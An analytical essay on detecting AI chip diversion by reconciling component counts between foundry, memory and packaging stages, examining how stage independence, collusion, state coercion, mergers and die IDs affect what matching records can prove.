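# Independence of supply-chain stages as a precondition for detecting AI chip diversion

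## How chip counts are compared between stages, and what independence means

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for AI work. It holds logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them. Separate production lines make the dies and the stacks, and a step called advanced packaging joins them. Each stage keeps its own count of what came in and what went out, and comparing these counts can reveal undeclared accelerators. If a memory maker delivered enough stacks for 110,000 accelerators and the packaging plant reports making 100,000, someone has to explain what happened to the stacks for the other 10,000.

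The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, especially to China, and needs to know where the chips end up. Researchers who design international agreements on AI need the same information about whole countries. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, proposes tracking every new chip in scope from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a controlled facility. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow and therefore easier to monitor.

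Reconciliation, the comparison of counts between stages, catches only a cheat who cannot falsify all of the counts. Does it therefore need stages that are independent of one another? And does it fail when one government has authority over logic, memory and packaging (a single-state chain), or when one firm owns successive stages (vertical integration)?

### From wafer to accelerator

A foundry fabricates chips to its customers' designs. It prints circuits on a silicon wafer 300 mm across and cuts the wafer into dies. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, estimates that 50 to 85 percent of dies made with the most advanced processes pass their tests, and large dies fail more often than small ones. A memory maker stacks dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, to make HBM.

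Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the packaging step, in which manufacturers place logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin silicon layer of dense wiring. They use an interposer because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between the two. Epoch AI also notes that manufacturers cannot make a single logic die much larger than about 850 mm², so newer designs put several dies on one interposer. The three stages may involve fewer than three firms, since TSMC of Taiwan dominates both advanced logic and advanced packaging.

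Each stage keeps records. The foundry knows how many wafers it shipped and which dies on each wafer worked when tested before cutting. The memory maker knows how many stacks it sold and to whom. The packaging plant logs the dies and stacks it received, the packages it started and the ones that failed. The accelerator's designer, which often owns no factory, lists raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods on its balance sheet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes collecting such information in international registers: one for critical components, one for chipmakers' production volumes and sales, and one for the custody of chips after manufacture.

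Some records track individual parts. SEMI E142, an industry data standard, lets a plant record how it assembled a package and link the parts list to the items its suppliers delivered, according to Huntley's *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain*. Die-level tracing lets a manufacturer follow a packaged chip back to its wafer and its position on that wafer, as Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* explains. In practice, the link between a die and its package is often lost because test and assembly data are scattered over separate systems with incompatible formats, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced Packaging Traceability And Root Cause Analysis*, an article that promotes one vendor's software for the problem.

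### Diversion and reconciliation

Diversion means moving chips or their components out of declared channels without reporting it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists several ways a state could obtain secret accelerators. A declared factory could under-report its output or run undeclared machines. Someone could build a secret factory. Finished chips could also go missing from a data centre, a warehouse, a shipment, or a facility that falsely reports destroying them.

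Comparing counts between production stages is best at detecting under-reporting by a declared plant, because the missing accelerators contain parts that a supplier has already counted. It is much less useful for detecting chips that disappear after a factory has accurately declared them. It misses an undeclared plant, one that appears in none of the records, unless that plant buys from one that does appear.

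Current proposals mostly reconcile records further downstream. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an auditor would match an export licence application against the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill and the receiving warehouse's inventory log. They rate documentation checks low in effectiveness when used alone, because people can forge documents and companies can hide behind obscure corporate structures. The treaty draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have domestic authorities check declared computing clusters against chipmakers' sales records.

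Those checks compare one count of finished chips with another count of the same chips. Comparing stages means checking the number of accelerators against the number of dies and memory components. Each accelerator uses a fixed number of these parts, and different parties usually keep the records for them. A forger can write any number of accelerators on a waybill, but that number must also be consistent with the number of parts used to make them.

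### An honest balance

Suppose a packaging plant reports 100,000 finished accelerators, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. The foundry's records should then show 200,000 dies delivered, and the memory maker's records should show 800,000 stacks delivered.

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, has these proportions. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's technical paper on a system that links 384 of these chips, describes a package with two identical compute dies that share eight memory stacks. Supply estimates by Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, a report from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, give nearly the same ratio. They estimate that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million packages, or slightly more than eight each. Their count of 2.9 million dies is also exactly enough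 for 800,000 of the older Ascend 910B and 1.05 million 910Cs, if the 910B takes one die and the 910C two. Nvidia's Blackwell also joins two logic dies with eight stacks.

Real books do not close this neatly, even when everyone is honest. When packaging fails, the plant scraps the attached dies and stacks along with the package. To find how many parts the plant used, one divides by the packaging yield, the share of packages that survive:

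parts used = finished packages × parts per package ÷ packaging yield

Epoch AI puts the yield of the more mature form of TSMC's packaging at 95 to 99 percent. At those yields, 100,000 finished accelerators use up the following:

| Packaging yield | Packages started | Logic dies used | HBM stacks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (ideal) | 100,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 99% | 101,010 | 202,020 | 808,080 |
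| 95% | 105,263 | 210,526 | 842,104 |

Yields of 99 and 95 percent are both ordinary, but the difference between them is about 34,000 stacks, enough for more than 4,000 accelerators. An inspector therefore needs the scrap records too, and preferably access to the scrap itself. Counting wafers instead of tested dies increases the uncertainty. Wafers with room for 400,000 dies give 200,000 good ones at a 50 percent yield and 340,000 at 85 percent, so an inspector who knew only the number of wafers and that the yield fell in this range could conclude very little.

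Timing opens further gaps. Epoch AI assumes that the foundry finishes a logic wafer about ten weeks before the sale of the accelerator, and that dies and stacks enter packaging about eight weeks before it. At the end of September 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chip components*, the unfinished Blackwell chips in Nvidia's pipeline had used up logic wafers but no HBM and no packaging capacity. Anyone who compared the three stages on that date would have found dies without packages, for an entirely innocent reason. Finished goods can also sit for months. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 of its H200 accelerators in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI spreads their production over all four quarters of that year. So the balance has to run over a period and include stocks. For memory at the packaging plant of the example it reads:

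stacks received = 8 × packages finished + stacks scrapped + increase in stock, where stock includes stacks in half-finished packages

The figure of eight must also be correct. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's newer Ascend 950PR probably uses memory other than HBM, and it expects the 950PR to make up about 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascend units Huawei produces in 2026. A reconciliation based only on HBM would then miss about half of those units.

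Outsiders can do a rough version of the same arithmetic without access to company records. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this check among the uses of the group's data. An analyst multiplies estimated chip sales by the number of parts each chip needs, then compares the result with independent estimates of supply. A mismatch beyond the allowance for scrap, stock and timing is a reason to investigate. A match does not rule out diversion, because the records will still balance if someone diverts dies and stacks in the right proportion and removes them from every ledger.

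### Independent of whom

Two stages are independent when the suspected diverter cannot coordinate their records and the people who control those records gain nothing from concealing diversion. Whether a foundry and a memory maker are independent therefore depends on who the suspect is.

Financial auditors also define independence relative to a particular party, the company being audited. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the US body that oversees company auditors, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of that company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. The standard adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Similarly, three chip ledgers controlled by one party are not much better than one.

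For example, a memory maker and a packaging plant in the same country might have different owners. The memory maker delivers 880,000 memory stacks. The plant produces 110,000 accelerators, and 10,000 of them disappear.

If a shift manager at the plant stole the 10,000, he may have doctored the output log, but the plant's purchasing department and the supplier both still have receipts for 880,000 stacks. The 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald discuss also involves insiders, though senior ones. Prosecutors accuse three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Replicas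 that might satisfy a visitor would not change the records of the firms that made the dies and the memory.

If the plant's directors are behind the diversion, every record inside the plant is suspect. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the companion standard on fraud, distinguishes theft of a company's assets from false reporting and warns that managers can override controls and direct their staff to help. The supplier's invoices for 880,000 stacks are still useful because the directors cannot rewrite them. But an independent supplier can count everything it ships correctly and still be wrong about who its customer is buying for. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei got around sanctions by buying about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

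If the government orders the diversion, an official can tell the memory maker to record 800,000 stacks and the plant to record 100,000 accelerators, so that the two sets of records agree. Having different owners for the two firms then no longer helps to detect the diversion. Scher and Thiergart treat government-ordered diversion as the main case to plan for, since they expect attempts to subvert an agreement to come from well-resourced states. There is some historical evidence on whether officials can make every clerk and manager keep to such an order.

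For two stages such as memory and packaging, and leaving aside collusion (an agreement or order under which several stages falsify their records consistently) with anyone outside the suspect's authority, the answer depends on the suspect like this:

| Suspected diverter | One firm owns both stages | Two firms, one country | Two firms, two countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee at one stage | Mostly independent | Independent | Independent |
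| The firm that runs the packaging | Not independent | Independent | Independent |
| The government over the packaging | Not independent | Not independent | Independent |

Vertical integration therefore removes independence one step earlier than a single-state chain does. The table also bases independence on ownership and borders, which is only roughly right. People call stages independent when they have different owners, answer to different governments, have different interests, or had their information collected separately. Any of these can be true without the others.

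Ownership is the easiest tie to look up and probably the least informative. When an auditor relies on a specialist engaged by the company, AS 1105 requires the auditor to assess whether the company can influence the specialist's findings, and the ties it mentions include employment, contracts and family as well as ownership. A supplier also has reasons to oblige a very large customer, whoever owns the supplier. Nvidia, for example, took about 69 percent of the world's HBM by value in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

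A border limits what a government can order, but firms on either side may still share an interest. Patel and colleagues describe a trade in which Samsung's distributor sold HBM to the Taiwanese design company Faraday, which had another firm package it with a cheap logic die. Buyers in China could then remove the memory, which the analysts suspect was attached with deliberately weak solder. By this account, several firms in different jurisdictions had a commercial reason to keep the trade going, and a count of parts per package at the packaging plant would have shown no discrepancy. Buyers and sellers have opposing interests over quantity, since a seller wants payment for every stack, but neither necessarily has a reason to tell an inspector where the stacks went.

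Separate collection means that each stage produces its own numbers. If a packaging plant fills in its receipts by copying the memory maker's shipping file, the two records will always agree, but this shows only that the file was copied correctly. The links between supplier and customer data that E142 allows help trace faults but can have the same effect. The scattered, incompatible systems that frustrate yield engineers may be better for an inspector in one respect, because they suggest that each stage did its own measuring. AS 1105 addresses a related problem by requiring auditors who receive outside information through the company to check whether the company altered it, or to test the controls that would prevent alteration.

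An inspector can also collect information separately inside a plant that shares the suspect's owner, government and interests. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines to measure output, and continuously monitoring a factory's perimeter for undeclared shipments. If the suspect cannot tamper with an instrument, its reading is an outside anchor, meaning a count or measurement that the suspected diverter cannot alter. The stages of a single-state chain share a government and probably share interests, but inspectors may still be able to get an outside anchor, depending on what they can access and whether they can trust what they see there.

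## Theory: what matching records can and cannot prove

Suppose the packaging plant in the earlier example makes 120,000 accelerators, declares 100,000 and sends the other 20,000 to a secret buyer. Each accelerator takes two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and for the moment the plant scraps nothing and keeps no stock. The foundry has therefore delivered 240,000 dies and the memory maker 960,000 stacks. What an inspector sees depends on which of the three firms falsify their records:

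| Who falsifies | Accelerators reported | Dies reported | Stacks reported | Dies unexplained | Stacks unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packager only | 100,000 | 240,000 | 960,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Packager and memory maker | 100,000 | 240,000 | 800,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| Packager, memory maker and foundry | 100,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 0 | 0 |

If only the packager lies, its records conflict with both the memory maker's and the foundry's. If the memory maker lies too, the foundry's records still show enough dies for 120,000 accelerators. If the foundry also joins, the records match those of an honest plant that made 100,000 accelerators, and an inspector with no other evidence cannot tell the two plants apart. The diverter therefore needs the cooperation of every stage in the comparison.

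If all three firms conspire, they need little skill at forgery. They can omit a sixth of their production lots from the records they hand over, including the test results, shipping notes and invoices for those lots. The remaining entries are all genuine, so an inspector who asks for more detail learns only about the declared lots. Records that cover all production, such as purchases of blank wafers, could still expose the omission, so the diverter would also need the wafer supplier's cooperation.

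### Why more ledgers may not help

The same result holds for any number of stages. Let x be the true number of accelerators and bᵢ the number of parts that stage i contributes to each one. An honest stage reports bᵢx. The inspector divides each report by its bᵢ and checks that all the answers agree. To hide h accelerators, every stage subtracts bᵢh from its count:

false report of stage i = bᵢx − bᵢh = bᵢ(x − h)

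Dividing by bᵢ now gives x − h at every stage, so the answers agree. If the inspector adds a supplier of interposers (one per package), there is one more equation to check, but it also holds if that supplier subtracts h from its own count. Adding more colluding stages therefore does not make detection any more likely.

Power grid engineers face the same problem. *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) describes how a control centre estimates the state of a grid from its meters. The model is z = Hθ + e, where z is the list of meter readings, θ the unknown quantities, H the matrix that relates them and e random noise. The centre finds the θ that best fits the readings and checks the residual, the part of the readings that the fit does not explain. A residual above a threshold suggests a bad meter. However, an attacker who adds false data of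 the form a = Hc to the readings shifts the estimate by c without changing the residual. The paper cites an experiment in which such an attack biased a modern estimator by more than 50 percent of the nominal value without setting off the alarm.

In the chip example, θ is a single number, the count of accelerators. H is the column (1, 2, 8) and c is −20,000. Multiplying them gives the false entries in the last row of the table: 20,000 accelerators, 40,000 dies and 160,000 stacks too few.

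Earlier work that Bi and Zhang build on also gives the condition for such an attack to escape notice, which is that the meters outside the attacker's control are too few to determine the state of the grid. A packager acting alone doesn't meet this condition, because the die count and the stack count each determine the number of accelerators without the packager's count. If all three firms collude, they control every count and can escape notice.

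### Hiding inside the tolerance

Honest records never agree exactly, so an inspector has to allow some difference. If the inspector accepts up to 5 percent more dies than the declared output requires, a packager that declares 100,000 accelerators with two dies each could use 10,000 extra dies to make 5,000 undeclared accelerators. The packager could do this without accomplices, even if the foundry and the memory maker are both honest.

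Also checking the memory may not reduce this number. A failed package takes its dies and stacks with it, so one false failure report can explain why both are missing. If the packager makes 105,000 working accelerators but reports that 5,000 failed, it has accounted for 10,000 dies and 40,000 stacks. Its declared yield is 95.2 percent, which is ordinary for mature packaging. The die and memory suppliers cannot contradict the report because neither can see inside the plant.

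Comparing totals over several years helps if the differences come from random counting errors, because these go in both directions and partly cancel. It does not help against an exaggerated scrap rate, which looks the same every quarter. At an output of a million accelerators a year, a 5 percent tolerance would let 50,000 be diverted undetected annually.

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, treat inspection as a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data strategically. They solve separate models for material accountancy and data verification. For chips, accountancy means checking whether the dies that went in match the packages, scrap and stock that came out. Verification means checking whether the foundry's figure of 200,000 dies was true, which a perfect balance does not show.

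### How far a match should lower suspicion

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the packager is diverting accelerators, and then finds that the records of all three stages agree. How suspicious should the inspector still be?

The answer requires some assumptions. Let honest records always match, and let diversion always produce a mismatch unless both of the other stages cooperate. If each of them would join a diverting packager with probability 0.2, independently of the other, both join with probability 0.04. By Bayes' rule the chance of diversion after a match is

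(0.2 × 0.04) ÷ (0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.008 ÷ 0.808, or about 1 percent.

Now let both stages answer to one government, whose order to falsify the records succeeds at both with probability 0.9. The calculation becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.18 ÷ 0.98, or about 18 percent.

The same records are nearly conclusive in the first case but barely change the inspector's assessment in the second.

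Adding stages widens the difference. The last column of the next table covers an intermediate case in which, if the packager is diverting, there is a 5 percent chance that one order covers all the other stages, and otherwise each stage decides independently.

| Other stages compared | Each joins independently, probability 0.2 | One order covers all, probability of success 0.9 | 5% chance of such an order, otherwise independent |
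|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 18.4% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 18.4% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 18.4% | 1.1% |

If the records of five independent stages match, an inspector can almost rule out diversion. A small chance that the stages are under a common order keeps the remaining suspicion above 1 percent, about 140 times higher than if they were certainly independent, and adding more stages under that order would not lower it. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, study this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and tests of whether a number is prime. They find that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. They calculate that some analyses of the prime tests cryptographers use understate the rate of missed errors by as much as a factor of 2⁸⁰.

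Assuming that honest records always match makes a match more reassuring to the inspector. Scrap and timing differences might make them match only 90 percent of the time. In the government-order case, a match would then leave the suspicion at 20 percent, because honest and false records would be equally likely to match. If honest records matched only 80 percent of the time, a match would raise the suspicion to 22 percent. Gunn and colleagues' title refers to this possibility that evidence can agree so well that it should make one less confident.

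The other assumption, that diversion without full cooperation always shows, fails for small diversions. Suppose the packager has a 30 percent chance of staying within the tolerance without help. With two independent stages, the suspicion after a match is then 7.6 percent instead of 1 percent. If the packager always keeps the diversion to 5,000 accelerators, a match is no evidence against diversion.

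Repeated checks may help the inspector even when one government controls everything. If each quarter brings a new 10 percent risk that someone bungles the order, a conspiracy has only a 28 percent chance of avoiding a mismatch for three years. Twelve matches in a row would then lower the inspector's suspicion to 6.6 percent. But if a conspiracy that works in the first quarter keeps working, the later matches add no evidence and suspicion stays at 18 percent.

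### Who would join in

The probabilities 0.2 and 0.9 are only illustrations. Economists who study auditing, bribery and tax evasion have modelled what raises or lowers such probabilities.

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, considers a principal who wants information, an agent who does the work and a supervisor who watches the agent. In his example a worker makes parts and a production engineer samples them for faults. If the principal can observe all payments, he can get the truth simply by paying the engineer a fixed salary, which gives the engineer no reason to lie. But if the worker and the engineer can make side payments that the principal does not see, they gain by reporting fewer faults and sharing the proceeds. In the extreme case, where the principal observes only that the parts arrived, the engineer's reports become worthless and the principal would do better not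 to hire him.

In the chip example, the inspector is the principal, the packager is the agent, and the memory maker is a kind of supervisor because its sales records provide a check on the packager. But the memory maker already gets its income from the packager. A slightly better price per stack or a promise of next year's orders could serve as the side payment and would look like ordinary business. Tirole expects most hidden payments to be non-monetary. He also argues that long relationships help such agreements hold, and that this partly explains why organisations use outside consultants and civil services rotate officials.

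*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) compares free internal auditors, who may collude with the manager, with paid external auditors, who never do. It shows that the best contract may use external audits at random. The assumption that external auditors never collude is generous, and field experiments have measured how much it matters who chooses and pays them. The paper also finds that harsher penalties make it more expensive to keep internal auditors honest, because a manager who faces a larger punishment will offer a larger bribe to avoid it.

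Their distinction applies to current proposals for export checks. Avellar and Grunewald would apply their document checks to a random sample of chips, since following every chip would be infeasible. They name three groups that could do the tracing: accredited auditors, the company's own compliance team, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency. A compliance team can catch a dishonest reseller or employee, but it is not equivalent to the other two if the company is the suspect, because it reports to the directors.

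What if there is no honest auditor to be had? Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, show that two corruptible supervisors can still police each other. Suppose that hiding the accelerators is worth $100 million to the packager, who offers the foundry and the memory maker $50 million each to falsify their records. The inspector promises $60 million to a supplier that exposes the other's lie and fines the exposed supplier $60 million. The payoffs for the memory maker, in millions of dollars, are:

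| | Foundry tells the truth | Foundry lies |
|---|---|---|
| Memory maker tells the truth | 0 | 60 |
| Memory maker lies | 50 − 60 = −10 | 50 |

The memory maker and the foundry each do better by telling the truth, whatever the other does. The packager cannot change this by offering more, because it has only $100 million to gain, so at least one supplier would get $50 million or less.

This mechanism needs two suppliers that cannot negotiate with each other. Kofman and Lawarrée note that the principal must keep the supervisors from communicating, and that collusion becomes more likely if the game is repeated. They consider preventing communication reasonable when the principal can draw on a very large pool of supervisors. An inspector of AI chips has no such pool, and the same few suppliers deal with the same customers year after year.

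Kofman and Lawarrée also find that the principal can save money by sending the second supervisor only some of the time. Under reasonable limits on rewards and fines, this works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that he is second and does not let the agent know whether he has done so. A supervisor who knows that someone has already taken a bribe can demand more than the agent is willing to pay. An inspector who asked for the foundry's records only in random quarters might need to keep the packager uncertain in a similar way.

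### The people who know

Firms do not keep secrets; their employees do. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, use this to explain why employers rarely help their staff evade tax, although audits are uncommon and fines low. A large firm cannot operate without accurate records, and many employees see them. Suppose each of N informed employees has a small probability ε of revealing the truth, through a quarrel, a bad conscience or a plain mistake. If these events are independent, the probability that at least one employee reveals it is

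1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε at one in a thousand, the chance of detection is 9.5 percent for 100 informed employees, 63 percent for 1,000 and more than 99 percent for 5,000. Kleven and colleagues show that evasion becomes unprofitable once the firm is large enough. If those caught must pay the tax plus an equal fine, the threshold at this value of ε is about 693 employees.

Rewards for informers can greatly lower the threshold. The US tax authority offers 15 to 30 percent of the revenue it recovers in large cases. When the model includes rewards, an employee keeps quiet only if their share of the evasion is at least as large as the reward. With a 15 percent reward, at most six people can each have a large enough share.

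The 0.9 in the probability example is demanding. Under the formula, 1,000 informed people will keep a secret with probability 0.9 only if each has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of revealing it.

However, N is the number of people who know about the falsification, which may be far smaller than the workforce. A technician on the packaging line may know how many accelerators the line produced without knowing how many the company declared. Kleven and colleagues examine a version in which employees know only about their own pay. The firm then cheats on behalf of a few highly paid people, because every additional participant is another possible informer. They note that large firms' illegal tax shelters are similar, in that only a few key accountants understand them. If 20 people at a chip company prepare the false declarations while everyone else works from the true figures, the chance of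 a leak at ε = 0.001 is 2 percent. Showing the declared totals to the workforce would raise N, since anyone who knew the true output could spot the difference.

### When the state compels silence

Kleven and colleagues begin with the case in which all employees can commit never to inform. Everyone then evades, and the government collects no tax. They consider this unrealistic because ordinary firms cannot enforce such a commitment, although they mention that organised crime can, by threatening severe retaliation.

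A government can legally do so too, by classifying the production figures and imprisoning anyone who reveals them. If this reduces ε from one in a thousand to one in 100,000, the chance of a leak among 1,000 informed people falls from 63 percent to 1 percent. The threat of prison also undermines the assumption that people act independently, since a single well-publicised arrest may silence everyone at once.

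State pressure also defeats the arrangement in which two suppliers police each other. Suppose the government penalizes any supplier that tells the inspector the truth. In the payoff table above, telling the truth pays $10 million more than lying, whatever the other supplier does, so any penalty worth more than that makes lying the better choice. The inspector could raise the rewards and fines, but the government can raise its penalty too, and it may be able to stop the inspector from paying rewards or collecting fines within its borders.

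When the government itself is diverting chips, an informer also has no domestic authority to report to. In the tax model, an employee reports the firm to the government, which wants to know. An informer on state diversion has to reach a foreign inspector with evidence and probably has to leave the country.

Threats deter disloyalty better than they prevent mistakes. One way the truth can come out in Kleven and colleagues' model is for an employee to hand over the real records by accident. An official who has to make three industries' books agree every month creates many opportunities for such accidents, and threats may make subordinates less willing to report them in time. The model does not provide a way to estimate the size of this risk.

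### What a merger removes

If the foundry and the packager merged, the sale of dies would become a transfer inside one company. That company could hide the 40,000 unexplained dies by changing both the foundry's and the packager's records, but the 160,000 extra stacks would still appear in the memory maker's records. If the foundry merged with the memory maker instead, the packager still could not change either of their counts, but a single board would decide whether to falsify both.

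In the probability example, either merger leaves one independent decision instead of two. If the remaining outside party joins with probability 0.2, a match then reduces the inspector's suspicion only to 4.8 percent, rather than 1 percent.

Mergers between suppliers also remove their incentive to expose each other. If the foundry and the memory maker have one owner, that owner receives $100 million when both lie. When one division exposes the other, the owner receives a $60 million reward and keeps a $50 million bribe but pays a $60 million fine, netting $50 million, so it does better when both lie. Tirole reaches the related conclusion that vertical integration, which he defines as a long-run relationship, may be undesirable because it helps people collude.

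A merger need not change the number of possible informers, because the merged company still employs the people who ran the two production lines. In Kleven and colleagues' model, they are as likely to talk as before. The merger removes a commercial opponent that made its own decisions, but it doesn't give the owner a state's power to imprison people. This is one reason to expect concealment by a large integrated firm to be more fragile than a state's.

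Concentration has a similar drawback even without mergers. The small number of producers makes monitoring every chip feasible, as *How to Catch a GPU* points out, but it also leaves a diverter fewer parties to persuade.

### Whether only independence will do

If an inspector has nothing but declarations, reconciling them can reliably detect diversion only when the supply-chain stages are independent. Comparing dependent records will sometimes reveal diversion, because a government that orders false declarations may make mistakes. But a diverter who controls every declaration and makes no mistakes can pass every check.

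An independent measurement can expose false records even when they match. Bi and Zhang prove that securing a set of meters protects an unknown quantity against undetectable false data if and only if one can calculate that quantity from the secured meters alone. With no scrap or stock, the only unknown in the chip balance is the number of accelerators, so one secure count is enough. If the inspector personally counts 240,000 dies going into the packaging plant, a declaration of 100,000 accelerators is false, even if the foundry, the memory maker and the packager all support it.

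Scrap and stock add two more unknowns. The packager can accept the count of 240,000 dies but claim that 20,000 packages failed. This implies a yield of 83 percent, which is suspicious for mature packaging but perhaps not for a new product. A secure count of dies gives only the sum of finished, scrapped and stored packages, so the inspector also needs secure counts of the scrap and the stock to separate them.

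Counting finished accelerators as they leave the plant would require fewer secure measurements. Bi and Zhang's condition allows an operator to protect only the quantities that matter, here the number of accelerators produced. Counting them at every exit and checking the warehouse would give this number without any information about dies, stacks or yields. Fully protecting a large power grid can require securing several hundred meters. A packaging plant has far fewer unknowns, although securing even one count against a hostile government may be hard.

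The anchor also has to be at a facility that handled the diverted chips or their components. If an undeclared foundry makes the extra 40,000 dies, an inspector at the declared foundry will correctly count 200,000 and miss the diversion. A secure count of HBM stacks would still reveal it if the memory came from a declared plant.

Random sampling can detect hidden chips only if they are in the population being sampled. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a verifier check the locations and owners of random samples of AI chips from manufacture to destruction. If a diverter declares 100,000 accelerators and hides another 20,000, a sample drawn from the declared list will never include a hidden one. A random sample of just 25 from all 120,000 would include at least one hidden accelerator with a probability of about 99 percent, but the diverter would not make the hidden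 ones available for sampling.

An anchor can improve declarations as well as replace them. Tirole notes that a principal who can observe an outcome related to the truth can tie the supervisor's reward to it. An inspector with a rough but secure estimate of output could similarly reward or penalise suppliers according to how well their reports matched it, which would give them more reason to report honestly.

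### Why numbering every die does not solve the problem

*Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes how an untrusted foundry that has a customer's design can make extra chips with the same specifications and sell them elsewhere, perhaps without fully testing them. An inspector therefore cannot tell from a die's design whether anyone declared it. An obvious remedy is to give every die a unique number and keep a list.

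Many chips already have an electronic chip ID, or ECID. The blogger nacicankaya describes in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* how the foundry burns this ID into tiny fuses on the die when it tests the wafer. The ECID typically records the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. Changing it to another chosen number would require opening the package and rebuilding microscopic circuitry.

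The post proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its list of ECIDs without revealing the list itself. If the list were later changed, it would no longer match the published fingerprint, so an employee who deleted entries to cover up smuggling would leave evidence. The proposal costs very little and would protect against tampering after publication, even by an insider working for a state.

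It would not protect against a list that was false from the start. nacicankaya acknowledges this but finds the danger somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them, and then persuade TSMC to leave them off the list without anyone noticing. This is a fair answer for chips TSMC has already made, but it is much less reassuring for future production and does not apply to a foundry under the suspect government's authority.

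Such a foundry can make 240,000 dies and list only 200,000 numbers. The list then agrees with the foundry's sales records, the packager's receipts and the declared number of accelerators. In the earlier algebra, the list is one more record with the right number of dies subtracted. The foundry could also give a hidden die the same number as a declared one. An inspector who read the hidden die's number would find it on the list, and would discover the duplicate only by reading both dies.

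Some schemes give control of the numbers to a different party. *ICtoken* (2024) proposes a digital token for each chip, which the design's owner creates when enrolling the chip after fabrication. Extra chips from a dishonest foundry would have no entry under the owner's account. A locking system called active hardware metering would also keep them from working, even if someone enrolled them under another brand. This protects a design company from its foundry because the two have different interests, but if one government directs both, the designer can unlock the extra chips.

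Scher and Thiergart propose that key parts of the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. If the verifier also kept a register of dies, it could stop anyone from editing old entries, but the entries would still come from the foundry, so the register would not be an independent check on it. The verifier would have to issue the dies' identification numbers itself, or watch the foundry burn them in and count the dies, and that count would then be the outside check on the foundry's records.

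Chip ID numbers become more useful when an inspector obtains a hidden chip. If the chip's ECID is missing from a list that the foundry can no longer change, the chip is undeclared, whatever the other records show. If the foundry explained a missing die by reporting that it failed its test, the inspector could use the wafer position to identify that die in a working accelerator, which would prove the report false.

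## Field experiments on auditors and tax paper trails

Economists have measured how firms and auditors behave when they could gain from false records. The studies most relevant to chip counts concern pollution audits in India and tax collection in Chile and Ecuador. In each, a government wanted an accurate figure, a firm could gain by misreporting it, and an auditor or trading partner had its own record.

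### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences, but the state's pollution regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

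Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to run a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old system. For the other 233, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings agreed with these back-checks. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half 52,500.

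Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also sent back-checkers to some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors there reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, whereas 59 percent of the back-checks exceeded it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. The table gives the share of readings between 75 and 100 percent of it:

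| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

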